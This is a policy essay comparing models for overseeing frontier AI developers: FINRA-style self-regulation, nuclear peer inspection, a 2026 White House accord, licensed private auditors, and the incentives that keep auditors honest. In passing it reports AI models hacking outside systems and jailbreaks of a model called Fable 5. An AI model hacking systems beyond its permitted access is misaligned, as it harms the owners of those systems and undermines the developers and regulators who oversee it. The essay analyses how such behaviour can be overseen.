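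Most of the prominent supporters run companies that build or sell AI. Their approval is good evidence that the plan was feasible, but not that the body would be strict, since companies would also welcome a lenient one.

### The Treasury proposal and the stalled order

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprinted the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

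The Treasury's version would have let both Wall Street firms that feared AI-enabled cyberattacks and technology companies that were tired of inconsistent treatment help set the safety standards. This is an improvement on a body that only developers influence, because banks lose money when a dangerous model becomes available and so have a reason to ask for strict tests. But the report could not establish how the regulator would be funded, which assessments it would use or how far the SEC would supervise AI companies. The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organisations for decades, but these oversee brokers and exchanges, and its staff have no comparable experience with AI models.

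On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. The release caused AI-related shares to fall, and officials sped up their work to give the industry clearer rules. It also helped opponents of regulation such as Sacks, who criticised America for "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of models.

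The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that by late August officials had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of state-of-the-art models, but that the order had stalled.

On 14 September, CNN reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, and that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The same week, Musk called for the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release.

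Companies can create such a body without an executive order, but unlike FINRA, it would have no supervisor and no power over a developer that refused to join.

### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed American stockbrokers to regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. FINRA took over the job in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers.

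FINRA's power comes mainly from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong, so a brokerage can't resign and stay in business. Members fund FINRA through several fees based on their revenue, staff and trading volume.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, often after consulting members and the public, and the board votes on it. The SEC then publishes it for comment and approves or rejects it, usually within 45 days but sometimes after as many as 240. An AI body that had to wait 240 days could not revise its tests every quarter. If Congress copied this system for AI, the supervisor would have to approve only general rules and leave individual tests to the body's staff.

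FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its examiners can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. When examiners find a serious breach, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the offender, who can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules. Some brokers have argued in court that the Constitution does not allow a private company to hold such powers.

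FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can risk offending any one of them. A frontier AI body would have perhaps half a dozen, each paying a large share of the budget. As long as membership was voluntary, the body's staff would know that a developer that disliked a finding could take its money and its models elsewhere.

### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of leniency. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly said that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In 2021 FINRA imposed its then largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood, which had revenue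 of about $1.8 billion that year.

Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. The label warns investors and can force a firm to set money aside for future claims. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

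This number should be treated with some caution because SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, and such firms often represent investors who are suing brokers. The rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by dismissing staff with bad records, so some firms may have avoided it with little harm to investors. Still, zero is a strikingly low count among more than 3,000 firms, especially as FINRA had asked for the power.

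An older failure is more relevant to AI. Before 2009 several sources warned FINRA or its predecessor that the certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies might be fraudulent. The certificates turned out to be part of a fraud of about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's board later found that examiners had not pursued the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that certificates from an offshore bank counted as securities. An AI examiner with a fixed list of tests could similarly ignore a danger because no test on the list covered it.

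This doesn't show that a government agency would have done better. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud too, despite repeated, detailed warnings. That failure also matters for Hassabis's plan, which relies on a government supervisor to keep the industry's body honest.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power is a better example for supporters of self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny criticised both the industry and its government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the electricity companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they have funded ever since.

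About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants, who know the work well enough to notice shortcuts. The team watches operators, interviews managers and compares the plant with the best in the industry rather than with the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO doesn't publish the grades, so the pressure on a poorly run plant comes from other executives rather than the public. INPO's head presents the results to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the one responsible for a poorly run plant has to face others whose companies would suffer from an accident there. After Three Mile Island, they all understood that one company's mistake could bring new rules, long shutdowns and public hostility for the whole industry.

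The companies have a financial reason to earn good grades, in addition to avoiding embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The NRC can read INPO's reports, and it can close a plant.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that criticism from other nuclear executives, through INPO, had force only when backed by the NRC's power to stop reactors. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had promised improvements that did not last. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told Philadelphia Electric's directors in harsh terms that management was to blame, and in 1988 the company's chairman and president both left.

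Peer inspection has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the damage.

As in the nuclear industry, what happens to one AI developer can to some extent affect the others. Limits on OpenAI's next model came soon after the action against Anthropic. But the nuclear companies of the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and each can gain when a rival has to withdraw a product. Under Musk's plan for mutual testing, every tester would have a reason to exaggerate a competitor's flaws, or to overlook them in the hope of lenient treatment in return.

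The report by Amazon's researchers that preceded the Fable 5 recall was an early example of inspection by another company. Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. INPO's teams know what an ordinary plant looks like and can tell a serious fault from a common one. Peer inspection of AI would need a similar baseline before anyone could rely on its findings.

### The White House accord

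On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no new body. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign.

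The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its text fills about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording of the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should set up:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
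2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and other large companies organise their controls in much the same way. The fourth layer addresses a weakness of internal teams, which can do little if executives ignore their warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A team that reports to independent directors can at least take its warnings to them.

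The third layer is weaker than it looks, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. A developer could therefore get a better report for modest controls that worked as designed than for ambitious ones that sometimes failed. Each company would also choose and pay its auditor, who would have a reason to keep the client happy.

The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reports. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes the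 accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll about a week earlier, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to the same report. Self-regulation depends on a supervisor who is willing to be hard on the members, and such donations make that harder to believe, though they don't show that the money bought lenient treatment. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it.

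### The deadlines of December

The accord originally had no deadlines. Company representatives agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

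The remaining commitment is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Dates make it easier for outsiders to see which companies have kept their promises. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will check. A good auditor could use that month to press for better standards, but a company might prefer an auditor who wouldn't.

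Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor, especially when six of the world's richest companies would be looking for one in the same month. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in a report on third-party assessment that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. METR, one of the few with experience of examining a whole company, accepts no payment for its assessments, so no company could hire it as a paid auditor.

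### The Frontier Model Forum

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place to do so. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in July 2023 to advance safety research, improve technical evaluations and build a public library of best practices, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

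The Forum has taken up the problem behind the Fable 5 recall. Anthropic had begun working with several other companies on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In late 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of its rating framework, described in its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework scores jailbreaks on much the same four criteria as Anthropic's draft. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the problem with Fable 5, contributed to the work.

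Such a scale could have helped officials handle the June dispute better, because a jailbreak that let Fable 5 do only what much weaker models could already do should get a low score for added capability. But the Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and whether their ratings match real differences in risk. Outsiders can comment on the scale until 21 December, but the Forum will decide what to change in consultation with its members.

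The Forum has no equivalent of FINRA's examiners or disciplinary panels. It mainly writes shared standards, the first of the five tasks. Developers' knowledge may be more useful for this task than for any other, but their influence may also be most dangerous here. They have seen more jailbreaks than anyone else, and they benefit if officials treat most jailbreaks as minor. The Forum's report on assessment acknowledges that members often want different things from outside testing and that results are hard to compare without common technical standards. Comparison will be even harder if six auditors soon apply six companies' own standards.

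### Bengio's demand for a timetable

In July, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, accepted the practical argument for making Hassabis's plan voluntary at first. But he said that the plan absolutely needed a clear and precise path to mandatory rules, Kahn reports. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

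The accord supports his argument. The deadlines came more than two months after the signing, and they cover hiring people and holding meetings. Nobody has said what would make any of it compulsory. A voluntary system also works least well for the developers that most need testing, because a developer that has something to hide or is in a great hurry has the most reason to stay out. Hassabis agrees that the tests should become mandatory. A charter could easily meet Bengio's objection by naming a date for the change and the evidence that would justify it, though only Congress could make the date binding.

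Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators, even if they test well, can't change companies' behaviour unless others have set measurement standards, someone tells the people affected about failed checks, and companies have a duty to fix what testers find. FINRA can impose that duty because it can expel members. Neither the accord nor the Frontier Model Forum has anything similar.

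### Separating the standards from the money

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy offer a more constructive criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations). They think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but that its success depends on design questions that Hassabis and the Treasury left open. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on technology policy at the Council.

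One concern is independence. Critics compare a developer-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts by giving public representatives a majority on its board. But critics worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities. The same could happen to the board that Hassabis described, even if every member were independent when appointed.

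Testing frontier models raises a secrecy problem that FINRA never had, because the results, unlike those of a brokerage examination, might help a foreign military. A body with early access to every developer's models would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would lose its independence if intelligence agencies took control of it for that reason, but it could miss the most serious dangers if it avoided secret work.

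Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that allies such as Japan or South Korea would accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They expect the public to distrust an evaluator that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, and ignores privacy, jobs and inequality.

Their main remedy is to divide the work into three parts and pay for each differently.

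| Part of the work | Who would do it | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A neutral process outside the industry's control | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks | The developers |
| Evaluating models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND together with the Center for Democracy and Technology | Less clear, but developers would make commitments for several years and tie them to access |

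The division makes sense because large-scale testing needs expensive tools and computing power, while deciding how much help with a cyberattack is too much mainly needs people and time. A modest budget could therefore keep the industry's money out of the decision that most needs protecting from its influence. Tying several years' funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, also removes the easiest form of pressure, because a developer could no longer quietly stop paying or sharing models after an unwelcome report.

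The design has weak points too. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would supply the neutral money. Government funding would bring back some of the political pressure CAISI has faced, and foundations can change their priorities. Testing tools aren't neutral either, since whoever builds them affects what evaluators can easily measure. Three institutions would also have to work together whenever a test became obsolete, which could sacrifice some of the speed that made Hassabis's plan attractive. Think tanks also have an interest in a plan that gives a central role to research institutions and a "neutral convener".

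The other recommendations are more detailed than anything in Hassabis's essay. A small group with security clearances would help evaluators design better tests without writing the tests for them. Results would come in three versions: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. Scholarships, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest would make evaluation a profession rather than a step towards a job at a developer. Representatives of allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

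Nguyen and colleagues would also certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model on a particular day, because models change quickly and the science of testing them is immature. The White House accord is similar in that its auditors will examine each company's controls. But it lacks the separation that would make the results credible, because each of the six companies is to write its own minimum standards by the end of January, and an auditor it chooses will check whether it meets them.

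## Private auditors licensed by government

The six companies that signed the White House accord may hire any auditor they like. Under a licensing system, they could choose only among firms that a public authority had approved, and the authority could withdraw approval from a firm that did poor work. Private specialists would do the testing and the state would supervise them. The weak point of this arrangement is that the developer picks and pays the auditor in nearly every version.

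### The idea of a regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which built on a paper they had published in 2019. They thought that governments lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI in time, while companies that wrote their own rules answered to nobody. They would divide the work as follows:

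1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, for example a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to act as regulators and show that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the field has to buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one.
4. The government watches the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

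A private regulator that found a cheaper or more accurate way to check a model would win clients from its rivals, but it could not win them by being lax, because the government would notice the worse outcomes.

This works only if the government can measure outcomes. For self-driving cars, it can compare crashes per million miles among different private regulators' clients. For the catastrophes that most worry AI evaluators, it would have no outcomes to measure until one occurred. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods in advance, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare them.

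Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, has spent two years developing a version of this model. It calls the private firms independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets outcome-based standards, licensed IVOs compete to verify them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted label and "legal clarity". Hadfield and Clark would have required developers to buy this service. Fathom's version is voluntary, so the reward has to be attractive enough for developers to take part. Fathom also describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on independent verification. That description fits Google DeepMind less well, because its head wants an industry-funded body to run the tests itself.

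### California's SB 813

Fathom's idea entered California law through SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source.

Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the attorney general could not have modified the private bodies' plans and that each body would have audited its own independence. Because certification would have protected developers in court, they would have had a strong reason to look for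 the easiest certifier.

Legislators removed the presumption and put a state commission in charge. In a version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, the commission would have written minimum standards based on existing law and stricter ones based on current best practice. Legislators later removed the commission too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for approving IVOs. The agency must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit is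 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client within a year before or after the audit. The enacted version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. An auditor could apparently apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ended, unless the law's general ban on compromising relationships prevented it.

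The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, which place little burden on the company because they create a supply of approved auditors without requiring developers to use them.

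### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois has created demand for auditors by requiring yearly independent audits under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audits as the main difference between SB 315 and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

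According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the law requires the auditor to be qualified and to have no financial interest in the developer. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the law shares a weakness with the White House accord, because the auditor checks a developer only against the safety framework that the developer itself published.

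Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, and a bill may follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff helped with the Illinois and California bills.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices and gives officials some means of checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to applying the law, concludes that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. If California later made audits compulsory, it would already have a register of auditors.

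### The federal bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require audits nationwide. Section 112 puts the director of CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs. An applicant submits a plan with the benchmarks and methods it would use and explains how it would keep them up to date. The director may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

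Each large developer would have to hire an IVO, give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and be audited twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the law and with its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which neither Illinois nor the White House accord requires.

Under the draft's legal definition, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is an outcome in Hadfield and Clark's sense, but the draft attaches no numbers to it. Two honest auditors could disagree about how much good a model will do, and so about how much danger to accept. A developer would prefer the auditor more optimistic about the benefits. In practice, the plans that IVOs write and the director approves would become the standard.

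The draft's audit system would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have a year to hire their first IVO, so auditors would have about two years of guaranteed demand.

In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates the two jobs that section 112 had combined. Under section 4(c), any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer may carry out a yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework. This auditor needs no licence, and the developer may pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. Under section 5, the largest developers must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, both for models they use internally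 and for those they sell. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences.

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less opportunity to negotiate over a draft. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If a new capability or a change to the model invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. This addresses the objection that an audit of a changing model soon goes out of date, but only if the IVO learns of the change.

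The new bill also fixes a flaw in the June draft. Under section 112, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Read literally, this rule could punish an auditor that had warned the developer. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, an IVO keeps its licence if it reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

Developers would have a single national standard, but states would lose their own audit laws. Section 9 bars states from imposing new auditing duties for catastrophic risks, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of the section's targets.

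### What honesty costs an auditor

An auditor who discovers a serious failure can report it or conceal it. Suppose that reporting it loses the client with probability *q*, and that the client's future fees are worth *V*. Honesty then has an expected cost of *qV*. If the auditor conceals the failure, somebody finds out with probability *p*, and the auditor loses *L* through fines, lawsuits or the loss of its licence. Concealment has an expected cost of *pL*. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest only if

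*pL* ≥ *qV*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *qV*/*L*.

Suppose an auditor has a client worth $20 million in future fees and an even chance of losing it by reporting honestly. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million on average. If the penalty for dishonesty is $50 million, the chance of detection must be at least 10/50, or 0.2, for the expected penalty to offset that cost. These numbers are only illustrations, and the next table changes them one at a time.

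| Change | Effect on the numbers | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | *q* = 0.5, *V* = $20 million, *L* = $50 million | 0.20 |
| A public body assigns the auditor | *q* falls to 0.1 | 0.04 |
| The auditor has to leave after a few years | *V* falls to $10 million | 0.10 |
| Penalties double | *L* rises to $100 million | 0.10 |
| Auditors receive immunity from most lawsuits | *L* falls to $20 million | 0.50 |

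Paying auditors from a central fund also lowers *q*, because an unhappy developer can't cut off the money. Repeat audits instead raise *p*, the chance of detection. If the government repeated one audit in four and found four-fifths of the concealed failures in them, *p* would be 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is just enough in the first row.

The most common safeguard in these laws is a ban on fees that depend on the result, which California and section 4(c) of the *FRONTIER Act* both impose. The ban changes none of the four terms. A developer has to pay for an unwelcome report, but it can hire another auditor the following year, so *q* stays the same. For IVOs, section 5 leaves the details of payment to later regulations on conflicts of interest.

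Both federal texts do more about detection by allowing the licensing official to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings. Neither sets a minimum number of these assessments, so the chance of detection, *p*, would depend on the official's budget and willingness to order them.

The bills would weaken penalties for IVOs when they should strengthen them. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from the IVO's own wilful misconduct. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the official rules would be protected even then. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $10 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO.

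The protection from liability is this generous because an auditor who earns a few million dollars from a client can't pay for billions in damage, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Without some protection, perhaps no competent firm would apply for a licence. But Congress could cap an auditor's liability at several times its fees instead of almost abolishing it.

With lawsuits mostly gone and section 5 setting fines only for developers, the main thing an IVO could lose is its licence. If an IVO has *n* clients of equal value, losing the licence costs *nV*, and the condition for honesty becomes *p* ≥ *q*/*n*. With *q* at 0.5, the detection probability must be at least 0.1 for an IVO with five clients, but at least 0.5 for an IVO with one. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, expects the bill to cover only a "handful of companies", according to a statement from the Office of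 Rep. Jay Obernolte, so several specialised IVOs might each depend on one or two clients. A large accounting firm would have more to lose, but it might also hope to sell a developer other services, which would raise *V*.

The calculation leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest when financial incentives would not. It also assumes *p* is the same for every kind of failure. False accounts often come to light when a company runs out of cash, but a weak safeguard against biological misuse may go unnoticed for years because nobody happens to attack it. Without deliberate repeat testing, the chance of catching a lenient AI auditor is probably well below 0.2.

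### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm approved by the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Working with the regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

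The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 factories in their sample under new rules for two years. They assigned these factories auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

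Official approval did little to make auditors truthful under the old rules. They reported many readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, they reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The reform also reduced factories' emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters, which had most to fear from the regulator.

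In the experiment, random assignment and central payment lowered *q*, while back-checks raised *p*. The researchers introduced these measures together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the cheapest one might get a much smaller benefit.

AI audits would be harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can repeat a pollution reading at the same chimney and compare it with a numerical legal limit. Many of an IVO's conclusions would be judgements, such as whether management takes warnings seriously enough, and two careful, honest assessors might differ. Back-checks would work best on the parts that someone can repeat exactly, such as tests run on a stored copy of the model. With only a few developers and a few able auditors, random assignment would also sometimes pair a developer with an auditor who knew little about its systems.

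Still, none of the American laws and bills includes random assignment or central payment, the parts of the Gujarat reform that stopped the auditor's income from depending on the client's approval. Congress could include both and still use private auditors. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could assign each developer a suitable IVO for a fixed term of several years.

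### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when a government relies on private evaluators without changing their incentives. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. American regulators officially recognised certain agencies and used their ratings in rules about which bonds were safe enough for banks and other institutions to hold. A company therefore benefited from a high rating even if investors doubted it.

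Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned many risky home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned security to several rating agencies, hear their preliminary opinions and hire the most favourable agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

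Bad incentives were only part of the cause. The agencies also assumed in their statistical models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and many investors who paid for their own research made the same mistake. But the agencies had less reason to question the assumption because their clients depended on it.

Credit rating agencies' ratings of company bonds held up much better than their ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both. Thousands of companies issued bonds, so no agency depended on any one of them. But a few banks arranged most of the mortgage securities and could take a great deal of business elsewhere. AI auditing would look more like the market for mortgage securities, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

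Standard & Poor's did not settle government claims over its ratings until 2015, when it paid $1.375 billion, and Moody's did not settle until 2017, when it paid about $864 million. A penalty deters auditors only if they think it likely, and few people at the agencies in 2006 would have expected these large penalties.

Congress came close to adopting the Gujarat solution in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new complex security. The final law required only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. A similar proposal for AI would probably face the same opposition, because the companies paying for audits would lose the valuable power to choose their auditors.

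### Who approves the auditors

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the White House accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may carry out the promised assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. The other might leave its greatest risks out of the auditor's instructions and then publish a favourable report.

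Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit if developers had to hire firms like it. Her diagnosis is easy to confirm from the accord's text, but her remedies deserve more suspicion, particularly her suggestion that accreditation should sometimes be part of the solution, because accredited firms gain from rules that require accreditation. Organisations such as METR know more about frontier models than most accredited firms do, but may not fit a scheme built for commercial auditors.

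Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors have enough expertise on their own. Evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers get round their safeguards, while auditors know how to examine a company's controls and document the evidence. One commercial product already tries to combine the two by pairing the accounting profession's standard report on a firm's data controls with a certificate for AI agents, which assessors retest every three months. The *FRONTIER Act* instead lets an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it.

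Under the accord, no public authority checks any of this. A developer may not notice that an auditor is incompetent, or may not mind that it is lenient. A licensing official could refuse to license either kind of auditor. The official would need to know enough to tell a good plan from one that only looks impressive, so the federal bills provide for expert panels on particular risks.

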